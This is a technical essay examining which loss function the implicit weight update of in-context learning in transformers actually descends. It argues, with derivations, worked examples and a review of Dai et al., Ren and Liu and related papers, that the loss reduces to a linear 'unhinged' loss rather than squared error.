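# Which loss the implicit gradient step of in-context learning descends

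## Background: how attention to a prompt can be written as a weight update

In-context learning is a language model's use of examples in its prompt to answer a new query, with no change to its stored weights. To sort film reviews, for example, a user can type a few reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", then a new review without a label, and the model supplies the missing word. Each labelled example is called a demonstration. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, used a template of this kind, with at most 32 demonstrations before the query. The ability predates its name and is not limited to language; Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, trace it back to a recurrent network that learned regression tasks from examples in its input in 2001.

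In ordinary machine learning, an engineer picks a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, and an algorithm changes the model's weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This is called gradient descent. The weights do not change when a model reads a prompt. But the arithmetic of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can be rewritten so that the demonstrations in the prompt do change a weight matrix, and the change has the same form as a gradient descent step. A gradient is always the gradient of some function, so if this similarity is more than a coincidence, there should be a loss that the step descends, and it is not obvious what that loss is.

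### Attention without the softmax

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector $x$. An attention layer multiplies that vector by three matrices to get a key $k = W_K x$, a value $v = W_V x$ and a query $q = W_Q x$. Training sets the three matrices, which then stay fixed while the model processes a prompt. To compute its output at one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can attend to. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and exaggerates the gaps between them. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so the tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most.

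Linear attention is the same computation without the softmax. The raw dot products serve as the weights:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q).$$

Since $k_i \cdot q$ is the matrix product $k_i^\top q$, each term is $v_i k_i^\top q$, and one is free to multiply the first two factors first. A column times a row gives a whole matrix, the outer product of the two vectors. Take $v = (3, 0)$, $k = (1, 2)$ and $q = (1, 1)$. The dot product is 3, so the term is $(9, 0)$. The outer product $v k^\top$ has the rows $(3, 6)$ and $(0, 0)$, and multiplying it by $q$ gives $(9, 0)$ again. Adding up over all tokens,

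$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q.$$

The left side is a weighted sum over a list of tokens, and the right side applies a single matrix to $q$. The two are equal for every query vector $q$. This regrouping fails with softmax attention because $q$ is inside an exponential.

Irie and Gershman point out that the softmax lets a model pick sharply among many stored tokens. Without it, a memory that grows with the prompt is no more powerful than one matrix of fixed size, and in practice transformers with linear attention perform well below ordinary ones. Theorists mostly accept this loss of realism because it simplifies the algebra. *Context Collapse* (2026) defends the choice on the usual grounds that linear attention is tractable, that its training behaves much like that of full transformers, and that on linear regression one linear head does at least as well as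 softmax attention with two heads. This is decent evidence about linear regression but weaker support for a claim about language models.

### From gradient descent to attention

Take a linear layer, which maps an input $x$ to $Wx$, and train it on the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ one at a time, from starting weights $W_0$. At step $t$ the layer outputs $\hat y_t = W_{t-1} x_t$, and a loss $L$ measures how bad this output is. By the chain rule the derivative of $L$ with respect to the matrix is $(\partial L / \partial \hat y_t)\, x_t^\top$, once more a column times a row. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, by an amount that depends on the learning rate $\eta$:

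$$W_t = W_{t-1} + e_t x_t^\top, \qquad e_t = -\eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat y_t}.$$

The vector $e_t$ is the error signal. For the squared loss $\tfrac12 \lVert y_t - \hat y_t \rVert^2$, where $y_t$ is the label, it equals $\eta\,(y_t - \hat y_t)$, the residual times the learning rate. After $T$ steps the weights are $W_0 + \sum_t e_t x_t^\top$, and the output on a test input $x$ is

$$W_T\, x = W_0\, x + \sum_t e_t\,(x_t \cdot x).$$

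The sum at the end is linear attention, with the training inputs as keys, the error signals as values, and the test input as the query. If the test input is orthogonal to every training input, the sum is zero and the output is $W_0 x$, the same as before training.

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, derive this as a corollary of a proposition that has nothing to do with learning: any matrix built as a sum of outer products acts as linear attention over the pairs that went into it. They claim no novelty for the mathematics. Its source is Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, who proved that the perceptron, an early trainable classifier, is a case of their own method. The perceptron changes its weights only when it misclassifies an example, and then adds the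 example to them, with a plus or a minus sign according to its class. Its final weights are therefore a sum of training examples, and one can classify a new input by comparing it with those examples directly, without ever forming the weight vector. People call the weight version the primal form and the comparison version the dual form. ("Dual" has a separate meaning in optimisation theory, which is not the one at issue here.)

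Irie and colleagues applied the formula to a network with two hidden layers, which they trained on images of handwritten digits for 3,000 updates of 128 images each. They recorded every input to every linear layer, or 384,000 inputs per layer. For each test image, they added up the attention weights by class. Among images the network classified correctly, the class with the largest total was the right one 84.7 percent of the time at the last layer and 75.1 percent at the first. These totals use only keys and query vectors. When the experimenters also scaled the weights by the size of the error signals, they found no consistent trend, presumably because size ignores sign. The values themselves were known, because backpropagation had computed every $e_t$ from a loss the experimenters had chosen.

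### From attention back to gradient descent

Dai and colleagues ran the algebra in reverse. They start from one attention head in a pretrained model with demonstrations in its prompt. Let the columns of $X'$ be the vectors of the demonstration tokens, and the columns of $X$ the vectors of the query's own tokens up to the current one. Write $[X'; X]$ for the two side by side. The head's output (their equation 10) is

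$$W_V [X'; X]\; \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K [X'; X])^\top q}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

They drop the softmax and the scaling factor $\sqrt d$, and they present this openly as an approximation for the sake of a qualitative analysis. What is left (equation 11) separates into a part for each block:

$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q \;+\; W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q.$$

No demonstration token appears in the first part. Dai and colleagues name its matrix $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} = W_V X (W_K X)^\top$, after "zero-shot learning", the case of a prompt with no demonstrations, and give it the role that $W_0$ had in the trained layer. The second part is linear attention over the demonstration tokens, which regroups into a sum of outer products. Equation 12 ends with the output $(W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}})\, q$, where

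$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}} = \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top.$$

Once the softmax is removed, every line of this derivation is exact, but the next step is an analogy. In the trained layer, the vector in the value position was $e_i$, which Dai and colleagues defined as an output gradient times minus the learning rate. In the attention head, the vector in that position is $W_V x'_i$, a linear projection of a token. Directly after equation 12, they write that they regard $W_V X'$ as meta-gradients "by analogy with E", the matrix of error signals. (Pseudo-gradient is a more cautious name for a value vector in this role.) The first derivation obtained its outer products from a loss, but for the attention head they give no loss whose derivative is $W_V x'_i$, and no prediction on the demonstrations to which such a loss could apply.

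The gap is easy to overlook because Dai and colleagues did use a specific loss when they tested their reading. They fine-tuned the same models on the same demonstrations, using backpropagation with next-token prediction as the objective, and compared the results with in-context learning. Nothing in the derivation shows that the attention head's implicit update uses that objective too. Ren and Liu (2023) raise this objection in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, calling the link "more of a formal resemblance" and observing that it leaves both the loss and the training data unspecified. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* (2025) later restates the linear case and still requires only "some differentiable loss".

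The sum in $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ has one outer product per token, not one per demonstration. A film review with its label takes up many tokens, so it adds many outer products, most of them from words of the review or the template. In the trained layer, by contrast, each outer product combined one training input with its error.

$W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ also depends on the demonstrations after the first attention layer. By then the query's own tokens have taken in information from the demonstrations, so $X$ differs from what it would be in a prompt without them. *Batch-ICL* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) processes each demonstration in a separate prompt and averages the updates, so it has to treat the starting weights in each prompt as only approximately the zero-shot weights. The paper uses the same flow of information to explain why the order of demonstrations affects a model's answers.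 A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, but each token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so reordering the demonstrations changes the terms themselves.

### Inner loss and outer loss

Much of the confusion in this area comes from conflating two losses. The outer loss is the one used to train the transformer, which for a language model is the error in predicting the next token over a very large body of text. Training on this loss sets $W_K$, $W_Q$ and $W_V$ before any prompt arrives. The inner loss, if there is one, is the function that $\Delta W$ descends within a single prompt, starting from $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$. Irie and Gershman make the same distinction between an external objective, which trains the slow weights, and a local objective, which governs a fast weight matrix that changes as the model reads.

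The inner and outer losses need not have the same form. Ren and Liu trained a single attention layer on linear regression tasks, with squared error on the query's answer as the outer loss. The inner loss they derive for this layer is a sum of inner products, which is linear in the weights, rather than a squared error. A low outer loss is good evidence that the forward pass does something useful with the demonstrations, but not that it performs descent on squared error or any other particular function.

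### Checks on a claimed inner loss

The requirement that a weight update be a gradient step on some loss rules out almost nothing. As *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) makes explicit, for any matrix $\Delta$ one can write a function of $W$ whose gradient is $-\Delta$, so adding $\Delta$ to the weights is a gradient step on that function. *Learning without training* (2025), which expresses the effect of context on a transformer's weights as gradient descent, acknowledges that this form is less informative than the specific structure of the gradient.

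It is harder to show that the candidate loss is the only one possible. A single step gives the gradient only at $W_0$, and functions with the same slope there can differ everywhere else. Irie and colleagues also remark that one can split a given weight matrix into key and value pairs in more than one way, so the matrix alone does not determine the training examples.

A supervised loss compares the model's prediction on a demonstration with that demonstration's label. A loss built from value vectors also depends on the labels, because flipping a label in the prompt from "positive" to "negative" changes the value vector at that token. But this dependence alone doesn't mean that the loss compares a prediction with a target.

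Under squared loss, the update depends on the current prediction, because the error signal shrinks as the fit improves and is zero once the layer gets the example right. In attention, the vector $W_V x'_i$ does not contain $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$, so within one layer a demonstration adds the same outer product whether the starting weights already handle it perfectly or get it badly wrong, unless earlier layers have encoded the difference in $x'_i$.

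In ordinary training, the loss and the data are also fixed before the test input arrives. The linear version of $\Delta W_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ meets this condition, since it does not contain $q$. It is less clear whether softmax attention does. Ren and Liu keep the softmax by mapping keys and query vectors into a larger space where dot products reproduce the exponential, but their loss then contains a normalising factor $D$. They call $D$ a constant, but in their proof it is a sum over tokens in which every term includes the query vector. A new query therefore changes the size of the update, though not its direction. It also changes the starting weights, which come from the query's own tokens. In *Learning without training*, even less stays fixed, because the loss changes at every token.

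Finally, the step should lower the loss, which a gradient doesn't guarantee because it gives only a direction, not a safe distance. With squared loss and a single example $x$, one step multiplies the residual by $1 - \eta \lVert x \rVert^2$, so the loss falls only if $\eta \lVert x \rVert^2$ is between 0 and 2. A longer step overshoots and increases the error. In an attention layer, nobody sets $\eta$ by hand for each prompt. The lengths of the key and value vectors determine how far the step goes, so one has to calculate or measure whether it lowers a given candidate loss.

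## The linear loss that any such update descends

One candidate loss always falls, however long the key and value vectors are. Suppose some process adds a matrix $G$ to the starting weights $W_0$. Pick any step size $\eta > 0$ and define

$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{trace}(G^\top W).$$

The trace is the sum of the products of each entry of $G$ with the matching entry of $W$. The gradient of $L$ is therefore $-G/\eta$, and one gradient descent step from $W_0$ leads to $W_0 + G$. This holds wherever $G$ came from, even if its entries are random numbers.

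In linear attention $G$ is the sum of the outer products $v_i k_i^\top$, and the trace turns into a sum of dot products. With $\eta = 1$,

$$L(W) = -\sum_i v_i \cdot (W k_i).$$

The linear loss falls when $W$ maps each key to an output that points the same way as the matching value, and it keeps falling as those outputs get longer.

The gradient of this loss is the same at every $W$, so a step changes the loss by exactly $-\lVert G \rVert^2/\eta$, where $\lVert G \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $G$. Unless $G$ is zero, each step lowers the loss by the same amount, so the loss has no minimum.

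With $v = (3,0)$ and $k = (1,2)$ again, and $W_0 = 0$, the layer maps $k$ to zero before the update, and the linear loss is 0. After the update the layer maps $k$ to $(15, 0)$, which lowers the linear loss to $-45$. If $(3,0)$ had been a target, this output would have been five times too large, and the squared loss would have risen from 4.5 to 72.

Adding the penalty $\frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert W - W_0 \rVert^2$ on the distance from the starting weights gives the linear loss a minimum. Setting the derivative to zero gives the only solution, $W = W_0 + G$, so the attention update fully solves the problem of aligning the outputs with the values while staying near $W_0$. Every gradient step on every loss can be described this way once the loss is replaced with its tangent at $W_0$, even though the description sounds more like learning than a single step on a loss with no minimum does. The penalty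 also needs exactly the right strength, since doubling it halves the update.

### Softmax attention and contrastive learning

Ren and Liu arrive at a loss of this kind without dropping the softmax. Write $\phi$ for their map into a larger space, with $e^{k \cdot q} = \phi(k) \cdot \phi(q)$. Their dual model, the imagined linear model that learns from the prompt, is $f(z) = W\phi(z)$. According to their Theorem 3.1, the output of one softmax attention layer equals the dual model's prediction after one gradient step on

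$$L(W) = -\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i \cdot \big(W\phi(k_i)\big),$$

which is their equation 9 with $v_i$ and $k_i$ for the value and key of token $i$. The sum runs over the demonstration tokens, and $D$ is the factor by which the softmax divides. The keys serve as training inputs, the values as their labels, and the query vector as the test input. To prove the theorem, Ren and Liu differentiate the loss, take the step, and match the result term by term with the attention formula, where the query's own tokens supply the starting weights. This is the trace construction with $\phi(k_i)$ in place of $k_i$. The theorem assumes nothing about $W_K$ and $W_V$, so it also holds for a layer with random weights that nobody has trained.

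They tested the equality on a layer trained for linear regression with 11-dimensional inputs, using 1,200 random features to approximate $\phi$. With 15 demonstrations, the dual model's prediction matched the layer's output after 15 epochs of training. This match is a good check on the algebra and the code, but it doesn't show that the dual model had converged, because the gradient never shrinks and further training would have moved the prediction away from the layer's output.

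Ren and Liu interpret the loss through contrastive learning, a way to train networks on unlabelled data. The usual method makes two altered copies of each item, pulls their representations together, and pushes the representations of different items (the negative samples) apart. Ren and Liu compare attention with the methods that don't use negative samples. They treat a token's key and value as its two altered copies, and $W$ as a predictor trained to map the key as close as possible to the value. They note that attention, unlike these methods, has no separate encoder networks and uses the trained predictor at test time.

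The phrase "as close as possible" is inaccurate, because under the linear loss a $W$ that reproduces every value exactly has a higher loss than one that outputs twice every value. Ren and Liu say the loss can be regarded as cosine similarity, but cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors and equation 9 does not. They note that nothing stops the norm of $W$ from growing to infinity if one ignores layer normalisation, and they propose adding a penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2\eta}\lVert W \rVert^2$.

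This penalty measures distance from zero rather than from $W_0$. Its gradient at the starting weights is $\alpha W_0/\eta$, so the step now leads to $(1-\alpha)W_0 + \Delta W$. The starting weights shrink, but the demonstrations' contribution is unchanged. In the modified attention layer, this shrinkage multiplies the values of the query's own tokens by $1 - \alpha$.

Ren and Liu trained layers with several values of $\alpha$ on the regression task. A positive $\alpha$, which penalizes a large norm, should have helped if the unbounded norm were a real defect, but layers with positive $\alpha$ converged to a poorer result. With negative $\alpha$, which rewards a large norm, training went faster and reached about the same final result as the unmodified layer. Ren and Liu acknowledge that this is a little contrary to what they intended, and suggest that a suitable $\alpha$ helps to keep the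 attention matrix at full rank. More simply, a single step cannot diverge to infinity, so the penalty was not needed. The experiment varied the weight of the query's own tokens relative to the demonstrations, and the outer loss determined which weighting was better.

Two other modifications worked somewhat better. Applying a two-layer network to the keys, by analogy with stronger data augmentation, slowed training at first but led to a better solution. Subtracting a small multiple of three poorly matching tokens, by analogy with negative samples, sped up convergence slightly. So the contrastive reading suggests modifications to try. But the extra network also adds parameters, and a useful change to the architecture is weak evidence about which loss the original layer descends.

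Ren and Liu also prove a generalisation bound. They take the $W$ with the lowest linear loss on the demonstration tokens, among all $W$ whose norm is below some limit, and show that its expected loss on new tokens from the same task approaches the best possible as the number of demonstration tokens grows. An attention layer does not generally compute this $W$. The constrained minimiser is the demonstration sum rescaled to the maximum norm, whereas the layer adds the sum to $W_0$ without rescaling it. Also, a low linear loss on new tokens would mean that the outputs line up with the value vectors, but the answers could still be wrong.

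### One token at a time

*Learning without training* puts the implicit update in a different matrix, the first weight matrix $W$ of the feed-forward network that follows attention in a transformer block. Write $A(x)$ for the attention output at the query token $x$ without any context, and $A(C,x)$ for the output with context $C$. To reproduce the effect of the context from $A(x)$ alone, one adds

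$$\Delta W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}$$

to $W$. When this matrix multiplies $A(x)$, the denominator cancels and what remains is $W(A(C,x) - A(x))$, exactly the missing part. Many other matrices would also do the job. Theorem 2.3 in the 2026 version of the paper shows that this one has the smallest norm. With a matching correction to the biases, the same approach works for a whole stack of blocks, and in a 10-layer transformer the patched and ordinary forward passes agreed to about $10^{-6}$.

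Proposition 2.6 then adds the context tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$ one by one. If $W_i$ denotes the weights that stand in for the first $i$ tokens, then

$$W_{i+1} = W_i - h\,\nabla_W L_i(W_i), \qquad L_i(W) = \mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W),$$

with step size $h = 1/\lVert A(x) \rVert^2$ and $\Delta_i = -W_0 d_i\,A(x)^\top$, where $d_i$ is the change in the attention output at $x$ when token $c_{i+1}$ joins the context.

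The proof defines $\Delta_i$ by $W_{i+1} - W_i = -h\Delta_i$. The gradient of $\mathrm{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W)$ with respect to $W$ is $\Delta_i$, so each update is a gradient step on this linear loss with step size $h$. The same argument works for any sequence of matrices. Remark 2.7, also in the 2026 version, acknowledges that the gradient form is an algebraic consequence of the updates being additive.

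It helps to write this loss in the same form as the one for attention:

$$L_i(W) = -(W_0 d_i)\cdot\big(W A(x)\big).$$

The vector $W_0 d_i$ is in the value position and $A(x)$ is in the key position. In the attention version every demonstration token had its own key, but here every step uses the same key, which comes from the query. Unlike ordinary training on labelled examples, the imagined training run therefore shows the model the same input at every step, and the demonstrations affect only the target output.

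### Whether the loss exists before the query

The loss in Proposition 2.6 cannot be defined until the query is known, because the step size contains $A(x)$ and $\Delta_i$ contains both $A(x)$ and the attention outputs at $x$ with the context in place. *Learning without training* states that, in a general transformer block, one fixed update cannot exactly replace the context. It proposes an approximation: compute the exact updates for a set of calibration queries and fit a single matrix to them by least squares. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the gap between the error on calibration queries and on 100 held-out queries narrowed as the calibration set grew from 1 to 100. So one fixed matrix can approximately replace the context, at least in this small setting. But the experimenters defined the loss that produces this matrix, with the model's own behaviour as the target.

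Ren and Liu's loss also depends on the query, through the normalising factor $D$. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* interprets $1/D$ as a learning rate that is larger when only a few keys match the query well.

For a single attention layer, one can fix this without changing the final output by leaving $D$ out of the loss, training the dual model on $-\sum_i v_i \cdot W\phi(k_i)$, and dividing its output by $D$ at test time, with the starting weights adjusted to match. In a language model where tokens attend only to earlier tokens, the keys and values of the demonstrations do not change when a query follows them, so this loss does not depend on the query. The query affects only the starting weights and the final division.

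The repair fails once the feed-forward network is included. In Ren and Liu's extension to a full transformer layer, the labels become $W_F W_V x_i$, where $W_F$ depends on which units of the feed-forward network are active. Which units are active depends on the query, so a new query can change the direction of the update as well as its size.

### Informative or empty

One can argue that the linear loss is uninformative because a loss of this form exists for any update, and the update always lowers it. An update computed from wrong labels in a prompt lowers its own linear loss just as reliably as one computed from correct labels. The division into starting weights and gradient is also a matter of choice. *Brewing Knowledge in Context* swaps the two, taking the starting weights from the demonstration tokens and the gradient from the query's tokens, and the layer's output is the same sum.

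The 2026 version of *Learning without training* replies with an experiment that compares the implicit updates with ordinary fine-tuning of the feed-forward weights by stochastic gradient descent on the same examples. Both lowered the test loss in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in closely similar directions. This is evidence that $G$ carries information about the task, which an arbitrary matrix would not. But it does not favour the trace loss, because the fine-tuning runs had their own loss, and one can report the agreement between the two matrices without mentioning any loss for the implicit one.

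A second experiment in the same paper measures how much the implicit update changes with each additional token. The changes shrink towards zero with attention but stay unstable when a recurrent network replaces it. The paper takes the shrinking as a sign that the model assimilates the context stably, and offers the contrast as an explanation of why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. The contrast may well matter, but the shrinking doesn't show that the weights are approaching a minimum of the loss, because a linear loss has no minimum. Softmax attention computes a weighted average of values, and adding an item to an average of $n$ items usually moves it by an amount of order $1/n$, so we would expect the same decay from a nonsensical prompt.

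We learn nothing new from the existence of the linear loss. Its constant gradient accurately summarizes how the update behaves in a single layer, but that behaviour is already visible in the sum of outer products. To learn more from the loss, we need to know what the value vectors represent.

### The unhinged loss

The easiest case to analyse is when the values are labels. Suppose each demonstration is a single token whose key is an input $x_i$ and whose value is a label $y_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$. The weight matrix is then a single row $w$, and the linear loss is $-\sum_i y_i\,(w \cdot x_i)$.

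*Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) studied this loss, apart from a constant, under the name "unhinged". The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is $\max(0,\, 1 - ys)$ for an example with label $y$ and score $s$, so an example stops contributing once $ys \ge 1$. The unhinged loss is $1 - ys$ with no floor at zero, so making a correct score more extreme always lowers the loss further.

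To get a minimum, van Rooyen and colleagues add the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$. The best weights are then $\frac{1}{\lambda}$ times the average of $y_i x_i$, and the score of a new input is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\pi \cdot \text{mean similarity to the } {+1} \text{ class} \;-\; (1-\pi)\cdot \text{mean similarity to the } {-1} \text{ class}\Big),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples and similarity is the dot product, or a kernel that generalises it. This is an old method, the nearest-centroid classifier, as van Rooyen and colleagues point out. The value of $\lambda$ changes the size of the scores but never their sign.

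Linear attention with labels as values and zero starting weights makes the same comparison, with sums instead of averages. For the film reviews, it would add up the new review's similarities to the positive demonstrations, subtract its similarities to the negative ones, and answer according to the sign of the result. This is a reasonable way to classify a review, but it doesn't take into account whether the model classifies any demonstration correctly.

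Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, show how badly this can go wrong. One instance of their construction has four examples, all with the label $+1$: $(1, 0)$, approximately $(0.05, 0.999)$, and $(0.05, -0.1)$ twice. The weights $(1, 0)$ classify all of them correctly. The sum of $y_i x_i$, however, is about $(1.15, 0.80)$, and its dot product with $(0.05, -0.1)$ is about $-0.02$. The classifier therefore gets half of its own training examples wrong, with no noise in the data. More steps don't help, because from zero starting weights each of them adds another multiple of the same sum. A loss that puts more weight on misclassified examples, such as the exponential loss behind the AdaBoost algorithm, would eventually separate them. (Least squares without an intercept also fails on these four points, so the example does not separate the linear loss from the squared loss.)

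The construction is a worst case. Long and Servedio cite work in which the unhinged loss gave reasonable accuracy on natural data. They find this unsurprising because, for linear models, the loss is closely related to naive Bayes, a simple and often effective classifier.

What van Rooyen and colleagues wanted from the loss was resistance to wrong labels, and this property carries over to the implicit update. Suppose that each label flips independently with probability $\rho$. The flipped label $\tilde y_i$ equals $y_i$ with probability $1 - \rho$ and $-y_i$ with probability $\rho$, so its expected value is

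$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y_i] = (1-\rho)\,y_i - \rho\,y_i = (1 - 2\rho)\,y_i.$$

The update is linear in the labels, so its expected value shrinks by the same factor:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \tilde y_i x_i^\top\Big] = (1-2\rho)\sum_i y_i x_i^\top.$$

When a fraction $\rho = \tfrac14$ of the labels is flipped, the expected update points in the same direction as without noise but is half as large. It vanishes at $\rho = \tfrac12$ and reverses beyond that. If the weights start at zero, flipping fewer than half the labels therefore leaves the sign of the expected score unchanged.

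The score on a real prompt varies around its expected value. With 32 positive demonstrations, each with similarity 1 to the query, the score is 32 without noise. If each label has a 40 percent chance of being flipped, the score averages 6.4 with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so some prompts would give the wrong answer. Larger samples reduce this risk. In one of van Rooyen and colleagues' tests, with 800 training examples and 40 percent of the labels flipped, the unhinged classifier made no errors, while the hinge loss had an average error rate of 42 percent. The data in that test were designed to make losses like the hinge fail. On the iris data, a standard set of flower measurements, the error rates with the same noise were 13 percent for the unhinged classifier and 35 percent for the hinge loss.

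Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, up to scaling and shifting, the unhinged loss is the only convex loss for which label noise never changes the ranking of any two classifiers. They also show that label noise shrinks the weights that minimise the squared loss by the same factor $1 - 2\rho$. Flipping labels in the prompt and checking whether a trained model's answers stay the same therefore can't, on its own, distinguish the linear loss from the squared loss.

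A single step from nonzero starting weights $w_0$ distinguishes the linear loss from the squared loss. The squared-loss step adds $\eta \sum_i (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)\,x_i^\top$, and random label flips shrink only the part that contains $y_i$. With completely random labels, the average update is zero under the linear loss and $-\eta \sum_i (w_0 \cdot x_i)\,x_i^\top$ under the squared loss. For a small enough step, the squared-loss update pulls the model's existing predictions on the demonstrations towards zero. Label-flipping experiments on language models could in principle test for this difference, if the value vectors act as labels.

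## Value vectors as errors and value vectors as targets

From zero starting weights, labels and errors produce the same first update, which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

Here, an error depends on both the label and the current prediction and vanishes when the prediction fits the label, while a target depends only on the label. The residual is an error. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, also produces an error, which is a vector with a one for the right answer and zeros elsewhere, minus the predicted probabilities. If the model gives a positive review a 50 percent chance of being positive, this vector is $(0.5, -0.5)$. At 90 percent it is $(0.1, -0.1)$, and it approaches zero as the prediction improves but never reaches it.

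The linear loss has a constant gradient, so its target and its error signal are the same vector, up to the step size. Ren and Liu can therefore call the value vectors labels in their main text and treat them as backpropagation signals in their appendix. Both descriptions are correct only for a loss that is linear in the prediction.

An error also requires a predictor. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out that the literature uses "gradient descent" in two incompatible senses. In work on small models, the gradient is that of a shallow function, usually a linear model of the demonstrations, while in Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments it is that of the transformer itself. In the attention identity, the predictor is the matrix $W$ of a single head, and its prediction for a demonstration token with key $k_i$ is $W k_i$.

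### Both rules on the same data

Take two demonstrations, $x_1 = (1,0)$ with label 2 and $x_2 = (1,1)$ with label 1. The loss is half the sum of the squared residuals, and the step size is 0.4. One rule multiplies each input by its residual, the other by its label, and both then multiply by 0.4. From $W_0 = (0,0)$ every prediction is zero, so the residuals are the labels and both rules add

$$0.4\,\big(2\cdot(1,0) + 1\cdot(1,1)\big) = (1.2,\ 0.4).$$

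| Weights before | Loss before | Values | Weights after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2.5 | residuals or labels | (1.2, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| (1.2, 0.4) | 0.5 | residuals | (1.28, 0.16) | about 0.36 |
| (1.2, 0.4) | 0.5 | labels | (2.4, 0.8) | 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | residuals | (1.4, 0) | 0.26 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | labels | (2.2, 0.4) | 1.3 |

After the first step, the layer predicts 1.2 for $x_1$ and 1.6 for $x_2$. The second prediction is too high, so its residual is $-0.6$ and the next residual step lowers it. A second step with labels uses $+1$ again and raises this prediction to 3.2, which undoes the whole gain from the first step.

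At $(1,0)$, the layer predicts 1 for both inputs, so it already fits the second example. The residual rule therefore corrects only the first, while the label rule adds updates from both and more than doubles the loss. Even the label rule would lower the loss from $(1,0)$ with a step below 0.24. At the exact solution, $(2,-1)$, however, a label-rule step of any size raises the loss. The residual rule does nothing there because the residuals are zero, but the label rule with step 0.4 moves the weights to $(3.2, -0.6)$ and raises the loss from 0 to 2.

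The linear loss for these labels is $-(3w_1 + w_2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two weights. It falls by 4 with every label step, including the steps that increase the squared loss. At $(2.4, 0.8)$ it is $-8$, below its value of $-5$ at the exact solution.

### Agreement only at zero predictions

In general, the label update minus the residual update is

$$\eta\, W_0 \sum_i x_i x_i^\top.$$

In the example with $W_0 = (1,0)$ this is $(0.8, 0.4)$, the gap between the last two rows of the table. The contributions of different examples can't cancel out. If the matrix above were zero, multiplying it on the right by $W_0^\top$ and taking the trace would give $\eta \sum_i \lVert W_0 x_i \rVert^2 = 0$. Every term in that sum is a square, so each would have to be zero. The two updates therefore agree exactly when the starting weights predict zero for every demonstration, which can happen even if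 the weights themselves are not zero.

The value position still holds a residual when another measure of similarity replaces the dot product. Deutch and colleagues review work by Cheng, Chen and Sra on transformers with nonlinear attention, in which gradient descent takes place in a space of functions. For the squared loss, each demonstration contributes $(y_i - f(x_i))\,\mathcal K(x_i, \cdot)$, where $f$ is the current function, $y_i - f(x_i)$ is the residual, and $\mathcal K$ is a kernel that measures similarity.

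### The causal-order argument

In the identity for language models, the starting weights $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ come from the query's own tokens, and their prediction for demonstration token $i$ is $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\, k_i$. If the value vector $v_i$ were an error of these weights, it would depend on that prediction.

But GPT models are causal, meaning that no token attends to later ones, so the query doesn't affect the demonstrations' keys and values in any layer. If a user keeps the same labelled film reviews and replaces only the new review at the end, $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ changes, and so do the predictions $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\, k_i$, but every $v_i$ stays the same.

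The premise about order is not in dispute. Dai and colleagues rely on it when they argue that in-context learning processes the examples in the same causal order as their fine-tuning does. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) use it in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* to explain why the order of demonstrations matters.

Now suppose that each demonstration token has a fixed loss $\ell_i$, which compares a prediction with something in the prompt. For $v_i$ to be its error signal, we need

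$$v_i = -\eta\, \nabla \ell_i(W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\, k_i)$$

for every query. The left side is constant while the prediction on the right varies. The gradient of $\ell_i$ must therefore be the same at every prediction that some query produces, as it is for a loss linear in the prediction.

This compares the vectors one token at a time, but the identity only requires the sums of outer products to match. For the squared loss, the conclusion still holds under this weaker requirement. Suppose the labels are any fixed vectors and two queries produce starting weights $A$ and $B$. The two squared-loss updates differ by $\eta (A-B) \sum_i k_i k_i^\top$, which by the trace argument above is zero only if $A$ and $B$ make identical predictions on every demonstration token. The attention update is the same for both queries, so it can't be the squared-loss update for both unless these predictions are identical.

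The normalising factor in softmax attention depends on the query, but it rescales every demonstration token by the same amount. In the worked example, the residuals are 2 and 1 from $(0,0)$, and 1 and 0 from $(1,0)$, so multiplying the first pair by a common factor cannot produce the second.

The argument has two limits. Real queries are finite strings of text, so they produce a discrete set of starting matrices. A curved loss could in principle have the same slope at every prediction those matrices make, but someone would have to design it that way, and neither squared error nor cross-entropy has this property. The argument also does not apply to architectures in which the demonstrations can attend to the query.

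### Starting weights in another place

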